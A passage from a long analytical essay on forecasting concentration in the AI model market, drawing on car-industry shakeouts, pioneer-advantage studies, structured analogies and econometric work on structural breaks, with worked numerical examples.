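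Grogan's own figures also fit poorly with his conclusion. After DeepSeek's release, Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from about $3 billion in May 2025 to about $9 billion at the end of the year. He considered the labs' valuations compromised when Anthropic's was $380 billion, and by November 2026 the company was aiming for more than three times that. Neither figure refutes him, since revenue can grow while prices fall and he thinks the valuations are artificial, but commodity suppliers don't usually triple their sales in seven months.

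Someone can look at the same industry and come to the opposite view. Moggi (2026), in *The AI Regime*, argues that concentration is built into the way AI improves. Labs get better models mainly by using more computing power and data, which only a few companies can pay for, and success brings in the means for the next round. The disagreement comes down to whether followers can stay close to the leaders cheaply. Grogan points out that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less initial computing power than its predecessor GPT-4.5, and got better results from the training that came afterwards. That does count against the idea that initial training must keep growing. It doesn't show that the whole process is getting cheaper, because later training and step-by-step reasoning also use a lot of computing power. (The DeepSeek figure has the same problem, since it leaves out earlier research and the hardware.)

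### Search and social platforms

In search and social media, the leader's size makes its product better. A social network becomes more useful to each member as others join. A search engine with more users collects more clicks, which it can use to improve its results and attract still more users. Both markets end up with one very large firm, and a rival with an equally good product may be unable to enter.

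In an earlier essay, as summarised by the payments news site PYMNTS, Wheeler also argues that the internet companies used openness to grow and then closed their systems to protect their position, and that the same firms are doing this again in AI.

Chatbots match only part of this. Someone who uses ChatGPT to draft letters gains nothing directly when a neighbour starts using it. The data loop may exist, but much of the training data is public, and according to Grogan, the businesses that deploy models hold the valuable private data. The evidence on switching also counts against the analogy, given how much of its share of web visits ChatGPT lost in the year to May 2026. Switching could get harder if assistants store years of a person's files and learn their habits.

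The search analogy does hold for distribution. Google reached its position in search partly by being the default on phones and browsers, and Gemini has the same advantage. People use the analogy to predict both that one of the old platforms will do well in AI and that ChatGPT will be the new Google, but distribution supports only the first prediction.

Even real network effects don't reliably protect the first company in a market. *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 2012), a review of the research, describes a study of 45 office products and consumer durables in which network effects shortened pioneers' survival on average, but lengthened it for larger pioneers and for more radical or technologically intensive products. ChatGPT arguably belongs with the exceptions, but a forecaster who says so should also explain what ChatGPT's network effect is.

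### Car making and shakeouts

Well over 200 companies were making cars in the United States by 1909 (Klepper, *The Evolution of the U.S. Automobile Industry and Detroit as Its Capital*), but by 1927 there were 44 (Ebert, 2023, *Number of U.S. Automakers Falls to Forty-Four*). The number fell by more than three-quarters in eighteen years, or about 8% a year. Forward Future counts more than 700 entrants over the industry's history, and by 1941 only the Big Three and a few independents remained.

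Economists call this a shakeout, and unlike the other analogies, it has been studied across many industries. Michael Gort and Steven Klepper, who started this research in the early 1980s, divided the life of a new product market into five stages. In the first, a few firms sell the product. Many more enter in the second, and in the third, entry and exit roughly balance. In the fourth, exits far outnumber entries, and in the fifth, the number of firms settles. Agarwal (1998), in *Evolutionary trends of industry variables*, extended their data to 1991, added new products, and found that the pattern held. Jovanovic and Tse (2006), in *Creative Destruction in Industries*, state that most industries go through a shakeout.

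This pattern provides a reference class, but using it as an analogy requires knowing its cause, on which the research is less settled. Klepper and Simons (1997), in *Technological Extinctions of Industrial Firms*, tested three theories of the cause in the American car, tyre, television and penicillin industries.

In Klepper's own theory, the cause is firm size. An improvement that saves a dollar per unit is worth a million dollars to a firm selling a million units and a thousand dollars to a firm selling a thousand. The larger firm therefore spends more on research, gets better products and lower costs, and grows further. In Klepper's lecture slides, this continues until no new entrant can compete and the later arrivals have to leave.

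A rival theory traces a shakeout to one major invention that only some firms manage to adopt. *The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry* (1994), by Jovanovic and MacDonald, fitted such a model to the tyre industry, which had a large shakeout in the 1920s. The data suggested that the cause was the Banbury mixer, a rubber-mixing machine invented in 1916 that raised the efficient scale of a tyre factory. The number of cars sold didn't seem to explain the shakeout.

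The remaining theory is that producers converge on a dominant design (a product format that suits most customers) and firms that can't make it cheaply drop out.

None of the theories fitted all four industries. According to a reader's summary of *Technological extinctions of industrial firms* on AcaWiki, Klepper and Simons found the evidence broadly favourable to increasing returns from research, but those returns came from improving products as well as production. Process innovation kept rising for years in cars and tyres, whereas in televisions and penicillin it was greatest at the start. Geroski and Mazzucato studied only carmakers and found that none of three textbook models accounted well for the huge early rise and fall in the number of firms. It is therefore fairly safe to say that shakeouts happen, but any particular explanation of them deserves perhaps half as much trust.

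AI looks like an industry in the second stage, since the OECD's count of language-model developers has risen about fivefold. If Klepper's mechanism is at work, the number should peak and then fall sharply, and the survivors should be firms that are already large. His slides also suggest that these will be firms from related industries, which tended to be the early leaders in new ones, as radio makers were in television and rubber producers were in tyres. There were 265 radio producers when American television started, and the larger and more experienced ones were more likely both to enter television and to last in it. On that evidence, Google and Meta look like the radio firms, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic.

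The comparison with the car industry could fail for several reasons. A small AI company can build on an open-weight model without paying for the research behind it, while a carmaker had no similar way to use a rival's factory. The total number of AI firms might therefore stay high for a long time while the number training frontier models falls, so forecasters have to specify which number they mean. Some AI developers also belong to governments or rich parent companies and can survive losses that would have closed a carmaker.

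American laser makers are an exception to the pattern. Their numbers grew for many years because different types of laser served separate uses, and fell only later. An industry can delay a shakeout for as long as its customers want very different products. Chatbots and coding tools may be separate markets, but a single general-purpose model can serve both, so AI looks more like the car industry than the laser industry.

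I would not carry over the calendar either.

Lieberman and Montgomery cite a study of 46 major innovations in which the average time before a competitor entered fell from nearly 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products introduced in 1967–86. The eighteen years that American carmakers took may be a poor guide to AI, where rivals appear within months.

### How often pioneers keep their lead

The platform and car analogies both assume that an early lead reinforces itself. *Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) found that early entrants stay ahead much less often than earlier researchers had estimated.

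Earlier researchers had mostly used a database called PIMS, in which pioneers held about 30% of their markets and almost half of them led. PIMS covered only businesses that still existed, and it relied on one informant per business to say whether the business had been a pioneer. About 52% said it had. Golder and Tellis instead used sources published while each market was young. For example, a 1960s magazine described Howard Johnson's, a pioneer of restaurant franchising, as the most strongly entrenched firm in its field, though few people today would name it ahead of McDonald's.

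The study used three samples covering 36 product categories. The first was recent consumer goods, the second came from a famous list of brands that had led since 1923, and the third consisted of categories with a well-known pioneer, such as copiers and instant photography. The last two samples should have been biased in favor of pioneers. The study defined the pioneer as the first firm to sell in the category, and the early leader as the firm with the largest share when the market began to grow quickly.

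| | Failed | Average share | Still led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pioneers, all 36 categories | 47% | 10% | 11% |
| Pioneers, 16 post-war categories | 44% | 7% | 6% |
| Early leaders, all 36 categories | 8% | 28% | 53% |
| Early leaders, 16 post-war categories | 6% | 20% | 44% |

Seventeen of the 36 pioneers had failed and had no market share. Counting only the 19 survivors raises the pioneers' average share from 10% to 19%, which closes about half the gap with the old figure of 30%. Golder and Tellis attribute most of the rest to misidentified pioneers. People at a successful firm come to remember it as the first in its market. The early leaders' average share of 28% is close to what PIMS reported for "pioneers", which suggests that PIMS may have counted early leaders as pioneers.

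Lieberman and Montgomery object that Golder and Tellis treated Xerox as a late entrant in copiers, behind 3M, when it could count as the pioneer of plain-paper copying. Reclassifying Xerox raises the share of pioneers who still led from 4 of 36 (11%) to 5 of 36 (14%), so the result holds. Golder and Tellis can also fairly reply that if every improvement creates a new category, every leader becomes a pioneer and no evidence could count against the theory.

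The same choice matters far more for ChatGPT. Companies sold chatbots before OpenAI released it in November 2022, which would make it an early leader, and the post-war record for early leaders is 7 of 16. If the category is general-purpose assistants, ChatGPT might count as the pioneer, and the record is then 1 of 16. The uniform prior from the previous section gives estimates of 44% and 11%. Golder and Tellis looked at who led around 1990, however old the category was, so neither estimate is a five-year rate. Pioneers in the post-war categories led for a median of five years.

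Their sample is biased too, because they chose only well-established categories and left out markets that never took off, where pioneers presumably did worse. They also didn't separate the effect of entering first from the effects of price, advertising or good management.

Other studies find more advantage for early entrants. Money market funds are easy to copy, yet first movers held 29.2% of their markets on average, second movers 19.2% and third movers 5.7%. Lieberman and Montgomery review studies of survival, whose findings range from a large disadvantage for pioneers to a clear advantage. They conclude that an early lead lasts only where something specific protects it, and they name four candidates: technology that rivals can't copy, scarce assets that the first firm can buy up, customers' switching costs, and network effects. They add that rivals leapfrog a pioneer most easily when products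 improve rapidly and customers agree on what counts as better. The market for AI models fits both conditions fairly well.

### Structured analogies

An expert who thinks of railways first will usually reason from railways. Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong designed a procedure called structured analogies to limit this, and described it in *Structured analogies for forecasting* (2007).

1. An administrator describes the situation and lists the possible outcomes.
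2. Each expert lists as many analogies as he or she can think of.
3. The expert rates how similar each analogy is to the situation.
4. The expert matches the outcome of each analogy to one of the possible outcomes.
5. The administrator, not the expert, derives the forecast from these answers.

Suppose an expert is asked what the market for AI models will look like in 2036 and gives the following answers (the ratings are invented).

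| Analogy | Similarity, out of 10 | Matching outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Search engines | 7 | A few firms that set their own prices |
| Electricity supply | 6 | A few firms with regulated prices |
| Railways | 5 | A few firms with regulated prices |
| Car making | 2 | A few firms that set their own prices |

If the administrator takes the outcome of the most similar analogy, she forecasts that the firms will set their own prices. If she adds up the ratings instead, regulated prices get 11 points and unregulated prices get 9, so she forecasts regulated prices with a probability of 55%. Both rules are reasonable, so she should pick one before seeing the answers.

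Green and Armstrong tested the procedure on eight real conflicts, asking experts to predict which of several possible decisions the parties made. Unaided experts were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. Experts using structured analogies were right 46% of the time, and those who could think of two or more analogies and had direct experience of the closest one were right 60% of the time. Letting experts collaborate didn't help.

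The gain from 32 to 46% comes from comparing methods, and it is decent for a procedure that takes so little effort. The 60% is harder to interpret because experts were not randomly assigned to know two analogies. Those who did may have known more in general, or the conflicts that brought several analogies to mind may have been easier to predict. The result is most safely used to choose which experts to ask.

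The procedure doesn't correct for a loaded question. Green and Armstrong later applied it to what they called the global warming alarm movement, collecting candidates from the literature and from experts with different viewpoints and screening them against stated criteria. *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013), on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, found the general approach appealing and the execution "disturbingly flawed". One worry is the wording of the target. People asked for cases similar to an "alarm" will think of events remembered as alarms, and most of those were false. Asking for analogies to "the AI bubble" would have the same effect.

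### From conflicts to industries

Eight conflicts are thin evidence for forecasting an industry, and the differences between the two mostly make analogies harder to use for industries. A conflict has a few identifiable parties and a short list of possible decisions, and it ends. An industry's structure results from thousands of decisions over decades, and the forecaster has to divide a continuous quantity like the HHI into outcomes before experts can match analogies to them. Direct experience is also much scarcer. A labour negotiator may have sat through thirty disputes, but hardly anyone has worked through the whole life of two industries, and nobody alive worked through the railway mania. Experts on AI would be rating analogies they had read about, and many would have read the same books, so ten experts naming railways would count for less than ten independent opinions.

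The procedure should transfer better to the individual decisions that a structural forecast depends on. In Wheeler's bust, for example, a lab runs short of cash and its board decides whether to sell or shrink, a cloud company decides whether to bid, and a competition agency decides whether to sue. Bankers and competition lawyers have direct experience of dozens of such cases, so they resemble the experts who scored 60% much more than anyone forecasting the HHI of AI in 2036 does.

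## Forecasting when the underlying process has changed

Base rates and analogies both assume that the new case comes from much the same process as the old ones. Economists have the most experience with this assumption failing, because their data series run for decades and they publish new forecasts several times a year. Timberlake, which sells statistical software, gives as examples the UK Office for Budget Responsibility's productivity forecasts and the European Central Bank's core inflation forecasts. In both cases, the average level of the series shifted and the forecasts kept missing for a long time afterwards. Timberlake calls a chart of such forecasts a hedgehog graph, because the successive forecasts stick out from the line of outcomes like spines.

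Professional forecasters kept erring in the same direction even though they knew about each error before making the next forecast, which is harder to explain than missing an unexpected change once.

### Why a shift in the average does the most damage

David Hendry, an econometrician at Oxford, has worked for decades with Michael Clements, Jennifer Castle and others on forecasting when the underlying process changes. The older theory of economic forecasting assumed that the model described the economy well and that the economy's structure would stay roughly the same. Hendry and Clements assumed instead that every model is wrong in many ways and that economies sometimes shift abruptly, and they asked which faults make forecasts much worse than the model's past fit would suggest. *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016) reviews this work, which found that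 most faults don't have this effect.

Suppose a model forecasts how many companies will enter a market each quarter but leaves out something relevant, such as interest rates. Its forecasts are less accurate than they could be, but its errors should be about as large as they were on past data, and they still average zero as long as interest rates stay around their usual level. If entry then becomes twice as sensitive to interest rates, while the average rate and the average number of entrants stay the same, the errors get larger but still fall on both sides of zero. The model misses in the same direction quarter after quarter only if the average number of entrants changes. This is a location shift, a structural break in which the average level or growth rate of a series changes.

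Shifts in level also tend to be bigger than shifts in growth. Hendry (2005), in *Robustifying Forecasts from Equilibrium-correction Systems*, takes 1.5% as representative of a model's ordinary quarterly error. Doubling an economy's growth from 2.5% to 5% a year would raise quarterly growth by about 0.6 percentage points, less than half of that error. A long-run relationship, such as the one between money holdings and spending, can shift by three to ten times that error.

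### The arithmetic of an old average

Suppose that a market has had 10 entrants a quarter on average, with a persistence of 0.5, meaning that half of any gap between this quarter's number and the average carries over to the next quarter. (These numbers are invented.) A model that has learned this correctly forecasts

next quarter = 10 + 0.5 × (this quarter − 10)

After a quarter with 14 entrants, the model forecasts 12. Random shocks with a variance of 4, typically about two entrants either way, account for the remaining variation. Then something, perhaps the arrival of cheap open-weight models, raises the average to 20. Entry takes a few quarters to reach the new average because persistence also slows the rise. The table leaves out the shocks and compares the old model with "next equals latest", a rule that needs no model and repeats the latest quarter's figure.

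| Quarter after the shift | Outcome | Old model | Miss | "Next equals latest" | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 17.5 | 12.5 | 5 | 15 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 18.75 | 13.75 | 5 | 17.5 | 1.25 |
| Much later | 20 | 15 | 5 | 20 | 0 |

The old model's miss never shrinks. After 15 entrants in the first quarter, the model treats the extra five as a temporary high and forecasts a fall to 12.5, while entry is on its way up to 17.5. Hendry notes that after such a shift the forecasts of models like this tend to move in the opposite direction to the data, which is how the spines of a hedgehog graph arise. The average miss for the next quarter is

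(1 − persistence) × size of the shift = 0.5 × 10 = 5

and it grows with the horizon. For a forecast four quarters ahead it is (1 − 0.5⁴) × 10, or about 9.4, nearly the whole shift.

"Next equals latest" recovers because it doesn't pull forecasts back to an average, but it is less accurate when nothing has changed. If the average is still 10, entry tends to fall after a quarter with 14 entrants, whereas the rule forecasts another 14. The variance of the series around its average is 4/(1 − 0.5²), or 5.33. Leaving out the pull back to the average adds (1 − 0.5)² × 5.33 = 1.33 to the model's error variance of 4, so the rule's error variance is 5.33, a third higher than the model's.

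Which forecast is better depends on *p*, the chance that the shift has already happened and worked its way through. The average squared errors are

old model: 4 + 25*p*

"next equals latest": 5.33

so the rule wins once *p* exceeds 1.33/25, or about 5%. A forecaster who is 90% sure that nothing has changed should still abandon a correct description of the past. The threshold is also equal to the variance of the series divided by the square of the shift (5.33/100), and this holds however many quarters ahead she is looking. It rises fast for smaller shifts. For a shift of 5 entrants it is 21%, and for a shift smaller than about 2.3 the old model does better even if the shift is certain.

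The 5% threshold applies to a completed shift. If only one quarter has passed since the shift began, the rule still misses by 2.5 on average, and the threshold is 7%. Simple rules recover from breaks faster than models do, but they can't predict them. Hendry also stresses that a shift after the forecast affects both methods equally, as in the first row of the table.

### Putting a forecast back on track

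A forecaster can keep the old model and correct its forecasts. The most common method is intercept correction, which *Seeing into the Future* describes as adding a recent forecast error to put the forecast "back on track". In the example, the old model missed by 5 in the first quarter, so the forecaster adds 5 to its next forecast of 12.5 and gets 17.5, exactly the average outcome. The simple rule was still 2.5 short. The correction also carries the last quarter's random shock into the new forecast, which doubles the error variance from 4 to 8, so it improves the forecast on average only if the chance of a shift is above 16%. Adding the average of the last four errors would raise the variance only to 5 in calm periods, but after one quarter it would remove only 25% of the miss.

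Differencing has the same effect by another route. The forecaster takes the model's equation for the next quarter and subtracts its equation for this one, which leaves

next quarter = this quarter + 0.5 × (this quarter − last quarter)

The average of 10 has dropped out, so it can no longer distort the forecast. Castle and colleagues show that this method is equivalent to intercept correction with the latest error, which means adding that error to the next forecast. For series that grow, the corresponding method is to forecast that the next change will equal the latest change, which Hendry defends on the ground that few economic series keep accelerating. *Forecasting (2020)*, a survey of the field, also notes that differencing removes the parts of a model that are prone to shift but adds variance.

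Castle and colleagues tested models on the Great Recession by fitting them to British data up to the crisis and then making one-step forecasts through it. The table shows the typical size of the errors (root mean squared error) in percentage points.

| | Annual GDP growth, 2008–11 | Unemployment rate, 2009–14 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard multi-series model | 2.04 | 0.90 |
| Same model, differenced | 1.14 | 1.10 |
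| "Next equals latest" | 1.61 | 1.00 |

GDP growth had a location shift in 2008, and differencing the model nearly halved its forecast errors. The simple rule removed about nine-tenths of the model's bias, but its forecasts were much noisier, so the typical error fell by only a fifth. The model's estimates of how the series move together were therefore still useful after the shift. Unemployment had no such shift, rising only from 5.5% to 8% while output fell by 6%, and the differenced model forecast it less accurately than the original. Castle and colleagues call robust methods a form of insurance, but as the unemployment forecasts show, they can reduce accuracy when no shift occurs.

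This evidence comes from one recession in one country, with 13 or 14 forecasts of growth and six of unemployment. The researchers also used figures published in 2011, not the rougher ones available at the time, which probably makes methods that rely on the latest value look more accurate than they would have been. Intercept correction has a mixed record. Many past forecasts failed even though the forecasters used it, and it makes forecasts worse when the change reverses on its own.

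### How much history to keep

After the underlying process changes, it is often better to keep some data from before the change than to discard all of it, as Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) show in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*. The older data bias the estimate towards the old average, but they also make it less noisy.

Suppose a series scatters independently around its average with a variance of 4, and four quarters have passed since a shift. An average of those four quarters has an error variance of 4/4 = 1. If the forecaster adds *k* older quarters, the average squared error of her estimate is

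(*k* / (4 + *k*))² × shift² + 4 / (4 + *k*)

where the first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance.

| Older quarters included | Shift of 1 | Shift of 2 | Shift of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 4.80 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 25.50 |
| 12 | 0.81 | 2.50 | 56.50 |

Including four quarters of data from before a small shift cuts the error by 25%, but including just one quarter from before a large shift makes the error nearly five times as large. Pesaran and Timmermann find that, in general, the best window includes more old data when the shift is small, when little time has passed since it happened, and when the series has become noisier. Noise matters because it makes each new observation less informative, so the old ones become relatively more useful.

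To apply this, a forecaster needs the date and size of the break, and both are hard to estimate. Pesaran and Timmermann simulated series of 100 to 200 observations, 5,000 times for each set-up, and compared several ways of choosing the window. No method was best in every case. When the break was large, testing for its date and using only later data worked well. When it was small, the estimated dates were poor. In one case the average estimate was observation 16, while the true date was 25. Averaging the forecasts from many windows of different lengths, without estimating the date, then worked better. That method and a similar one reduced accuracy by only 2 or 3% when there had been no break. The method that calculated the trade-off explicitly usually did slightly worse than simply dropping all the old data, because it relied on inaccurate estimates of the break's date and size.

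A model that carefully accounts for a break can forecast worse than one that ignores it. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024), in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, fitted a very simple model to monthly British GDP for 2019 and 2020, which included the Covid lockdowns, and used it to forecast the next eighteen months. It forecast well despite fitting the lockdown period very badly. A second version, with separate terms for seven sudden changes during 2020, fitted that period almost perfectly but forecast badly. They explain that an unmodelled shift pushes the estimated persistence towards 1, and a model with a persistence of 1 predicts that the next value will be close to the latest one. The second version accounted for shifts in the average but not for changes in the dynamics, and its forecasts improved when they added terms for the latter.

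Sprangers, Challu and colleagues (November 2026) reported a stress test in *SynForecast* that isolates the effect of how much history a method uses. They generated artificial monthly series of 144 observations, then copied each one and added a single jump in level, three times the series' usual standard deviation. Three methods forecast the last 18 months of both versions. Seasonal Naive repeats the value from the same month a year earlier. AutoETS fits a weighted average to the whole history. NHITS is a neural network, which in this test was given only the most recent 18 observations.

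Seasonal Naive lost no accuracy unless the jump fell within the final year before the forecast. NHITS was almost unaffected by jumps older than 18 months but badly affected by recent ones. AutoETS lost a little accuracy after any jump six or more months back, but it handled a jump six months back far better than the others. As the researchers had expected, each result follows from which past data the method uses. The test used artificial data with a single jump of one size, and the researchers work for the company that develops the software, so the results are good evidence about why methods fail after a break but weaker evidence about which method to choose.

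### Testing whether a forecast has broken down

After a few bad misses, a forecaster has to decide whether the method has stopped working or has only been unlucky. Giacomini and Rossi (2005) propose a formal test for this in *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*. They define a forecast breakdown as performance on new data that is significantly worse than on the data used to fit the model.

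1. Calculate the average squared error in the fitting period.
2. Subtract it from the squared error of each new forecast. The difference is the "surprise loss".
3. Average the surprise losses, multiply by the square root of their number, and divide by an estimate of their variability. A result above about 1.64 indicates a breakdown at the usual 5% level.

For the entry model above, the squared error averages 4 before the shift and 29 after it, so the surprise loss averages 25. The test checks only whether the model is doing as well as its past record would suggest, not whether the model was right.

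Giacomini and Rossi tested forecasts of American inflation from the Phillips curve, the relationship between inflation and unemployment, and found some evidence of a breakdown. They linked the surprise losses to the volatility of inflation and to changes in how the Federal Reserve set interest rates. If the link is stable, forecasters can use those conditions as a warning that a model is about to fail.

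The test needs a date at which to split the sample, and it loses power if that date is wrong, as Kreye and Sibbertsen (2024) explain in *Testing for a Forecast Accuracy Breakdown under Long Memory*. It also loses power if the forecaster keeps refitting the model, because data from after the break then contaminate the benchmark. Kreye and Sibbertsen's version searches over possible dates. It detected a breakdown in forecasts of European electricity prices after the energy crisis that began in 2021, but the results for American prices were mixed.

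Casini (2018) points out in *Tests for Forecast Instability and Forecast Failure under a Continuous Record Asymptotic Framework* that short failures can go undetected. If the entry model's squared error is 4 in 38 of 40 new quarters and 29 in the 2 quarters when it fails, its average squared error is (38 × 4 + 2 × 29)/40 = 5.25. The average surprise loss is only 5.25 − 4 = 1.25, which chance could easily produce, although a forecaster who saw those two quarters would certainly have reconsidered the model.

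A positive result doesn't determine what to do next. If shocks have grown but the average hasn't changed, squared errors rise and the test detects a breakdown, but the central forecast is still the best available and only its stated range needs widening. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, argues that a change in a model's parameters is neither necessary nor sufficient for its forecasting performance to change.

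### Detecting a break and predicting one

The steps described so far all take place after the break. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) reviews a large literature on methods that look back over a completed sample and estimate when the process changed. The statistical theory behind most of these methods assumes a long stretch of data on each side of the break.

A break that has only just happened is much harder to detect. In their 2016 overview, Castle and colleagues note that one unusual observation could be the start of a shift or an error in the data, which call for opposite responses. Suppose the count of entrants jumps from 10 to 15. If the average has moved, the best forecast for the next quarter is 17.5. If the statistical office later revises the 15 back to 10, the best forecast was 10. A few more quarters or a second source of data will usually show which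 it is, but the forecast may be due before then.

Predicting a break is harder still. Castle and colleagues list five requirements: the break must be predictable, relevant information must exist and be available in time, the model must already include that information, the forecaster must have a way to select such a model, and the forecast must be accurate enough to use. They distinguish the normal forces on a series from "break drivers" such as legislation, wars and natural disasters. An industry analyst may be better placed to predict breaks than a macroeconomist, since court dates, expiring contracts and planned stock-market listings are public. The analyst can know that a break might come in March, but not whether it will.

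#### When people respond to the new rules

Policy changes are a distinct cause of breaks. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that relationships estimated under one policy can't show what would happen under another, because people base their plans on the policy and revise them when it changes. This is known as the Lucas critique. Lawrence Klein had raised a similar concern in 1947, when he asked whether anyone would use equations of peacetime behaviour to forecast employment during a war. The breakdown in American inflation forecasts fits the critique, since Giacomini and Rossi linked it to changes in the Federal Reserve's behaviour.

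Suppose an analyst finds that mergers fell by a third in markets where regulators tightened their thresholds, and forecasts that a similar rule for AI would keep the number of independent labs high. A company that can't buy a rival might instead hire most of its staff and license its technology. Mergers would fall as forecast, but so would the number of effective competitors. The relationship she relied on came from firms that hadn't yet learned to get around the rule.

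"Next equals latest" can't help compare policies, because it gives the same forecast whether or not the government acts. Its forecasts become accurate again after the rule has taken effect. To compare policies, a forecaster needs a causal model, which is the kind of model most exposed to the critique. She should ask how the affected firms would adapt, and treat the past effect as one possible answer.

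The critique describes a possibility, though, and it applies more strongly in some cases than in others. Castle and colleagues use a relationship between British unemployment and the gap between interest rates and growth that has held fairly steadily for 150 years, through two world wars and many changes of policy. After 2008 it also forecast unemployment well, while a model based on output alone predicted a large rise that never came.

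#### Treating breaks as a class

One way to forecast across future breaks is to treat breaks as a reference class. Giacomini and Rossi note that tests for structural breaks look only at the past, with one exception, a model by Hashem Pesaran, Davide Pettenuzzo and Allan Timmermann. The model divides a series into regimes, the periods between breaks. It uses the lengths of past regimes to estimate how often breaks occur, and the differences between regimes to estimate how far the averages and other parameters tend to move. When forecasting, it allows for a new break in every future period and draws any new parameters from the distribution estimated from earlier regimes. For American Treasury bill rates, it gave better forecasts than the alternatives the three economists tried.

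Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much possible breaks should widen a forecast. Suppose a series has had two breaks in 40 quarters. With the uniform prior from the discussion of base rates, the chance of a break in any quarter is (2 + 1)/(40 + 2), or about 7%. Allowing for uncertainty about that rate, the chance of at least one break in the next eight quarters is about 42%. If past breaks moved the average by around 5 in either direction, this adds roughly 0.42 × 25, or 10.5, to the variance of a forecast two years ahead. Combined with the entry model's ordinary variance of 5.33, that raises the standard deviation from about 2.3 to about 4. The central forecast stays the same because past breaks don't indicate the direction of the next one.

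For yes-or-no questions, a forecaster can also avoid estimating the probability of a break. Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide (2020), in *Robust Forecasting*, consider a forecaster who can list the plausible processes but can't say which will apply. She finds the lowest and highest probabilities they imply, then picks the forecast whose worst case is least bad. Suppose the range is 0.1 to 0.4 and she will receive a Brier score. To minimise her worst expected score, she should answer 0.4. To minimise her worst regret, the gap between her expected score and that of someone who knew the true process, she should answer 0.25. Minimising regret seems more sensible, because the other approach moves her towards 0.5 only to guard against randomness that no forecaster could have reduced.

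### What carries over to AI

ChatGPT is four years old, so a quarterly series on AI assistants has about sixteen data points and covers a handful of companies. The econometricians worked with far more data, and their lessons apply to AI assistants better than their tools do.

The warning against old averages applies in full. In May 2026 a forecaster might have wanted to predict ChatGPT's share of visits to AI websites in October. Its share had been about 76% in June 2025 and was now about 53%. Averaging the two figures gives 64.5%, and continuing the fall of about two points a month gives 42.5%. "Next equals latest" gives 53%. Momentic's figure for October was 56.6%, so the simple rule missed by about 4 points, the average by 8 and the trend by 14. This is a single case that mixes two firms' counts, but it does show why the plain rule should be the benchmark that any cleverer forecast has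 to beat. (A later section reports how such rules did on the revenue of AI labs.)

The break-even calculation also needs very little data. An analyst who can guess the normal variation in a series and the size of a plausible shift can work out how likely the shift has to be before she should drop the old average. Even if both guesses are poor, her decision often stays the same because the break-even probability is far from her own estimate of the chance of a shift. As a crude test, she can also check whether her forecasts keep missing on the same side. Five misses in a row on the same side happen by luck only one time in 16.

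Formal tests need more data than the AI industry provides. Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations required at least ten observations between one break and the next, and sixteen quarters are too few for two such periods. Kreye and Sibbertsen used 500 observations to check how their test behaves. Monthly or weekly figures would give a longer series, but mostly by recording the same few events more often. Adding companies helps less than it seems to, because market shares sum to 100%, so the others gain whatever ChatGPT loses. *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks* notes that the sample after a break is usually small even when the whole history is long, and in AI the whole history is short too.

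Treating breaks as a class runs into the same shortage. Suppose an analyst decides that the sixteen quarters contain no break. The uniform prior then gives a 54% chance of at least one in the next five years, and the Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior that Freitas-Groff used gives 33%. The data don't show which prior is better. She could count breaks in older industries, such as abrupt changes of market leadership in search, phones or computers, but she would then have to defend that reference class like any other.

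Changes in measurement are a bigger danger in AI data than in official statistics. Castle and colleagues point out that a new method or definition can create an apparent break in a series when the economy hasn't changed. A forecaster who switched in September 2026 from Momentic's count of ChatGPT's share to Graphite's, which includes phone apps, would have seen a location shift of 24 points. Before applying any correction, she should check that the count still covers the same companies, products and countries.

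The long forecast horizon is the hardest limit to overcome. Intercept correction and differencing adjust the next forecast after a miss, which suits an economist who forecasts GDP every quarter. Someone forecasting the HHI of the market for AI models in 2036 makes one forecast and gets one outcome. Most of the shifts that matter will happen after she makes it, and those reduce every method's accuracy equally. She can still start from the latest value instead of an old average, and revise every year. Beyond that, she can only widen the range or reason about what might cause the shifts.

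## Forecasting market concentration among AI companies

Economists can estimate how many firms a market will support without relying on past cases. They make assumptions about what the product costs to make, how customers choose between sellers and how hard it is to enter the market, then work out how many firms could cover their costs. This method suits an industry as young as AI. But a wrong assumption about costs or customers gives a wrong number of firms, and in AI both have changed nearly every year.

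### The cost advantage of size

Training a model is a fixed cost, however many people use it, while running it costs a little more with each request. In a hypothetical comparison, one lab spends $1 billion on training and another spends $10 billion, and running either model costs $20 a year per user.

| Users | Cost per user, $1 billion training | Cost per user, $10 billion training |
|---|---|---|
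| 10 million | $120 | $1,020 |
| 100 million | $30 | $120 |
| 1 billion | $21 | $30 |

If training costs $1 billion, a lab with 100 million users pays $9 more per user than a lab with a billion, and the smaller lab might cover that gap by being better at something. If training costs $10 billion, the gap is $90, and the smaller lab will probably have to leave the market or find a rich owner.

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more could. In the example, if training is cheap, one firm can serve a billion people for $21 billion, while two firms need $22 billion because each pays for training. If training is expensive, the totals are $30 billion and $40 billion. Both markets are natural monopolies, but a second firm adds 5% to total costs in the first and 33% in the second. A forecaster therefore needs to know how large training costs are relative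 to the whole market, since the dollar amount alone is of little use.

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, describe other advantages of size. One model can check code, plan a holiday and give health advice, so a lab that has paid for it can enter many markets cheaply, an advantage economists call economies of scope. Advanced chips are scarce, and so are people who know how to train the largest models. Those people like to work where the computing power is, so an entrant has to pay them a premium to move. Korinek and Vipra thought that feedback from users' data, which also improves search engines, mattered but was not the main source of better models. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that this feedback can favour the lagging firm if extra data soon stops helping.

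### Why a bigger market may not bring more firms

John Sutton, an economist at the London School of Economics, explained in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) why some markets stay concentrated as they grow. In his simplest model, *N* identical firms share customers' total spending *S*, and each earns *S*/*N*² before fixed costs. Firms enter until those earnings only just cover the fixed cost *F*, so

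*N* = √(*S*/*F*)

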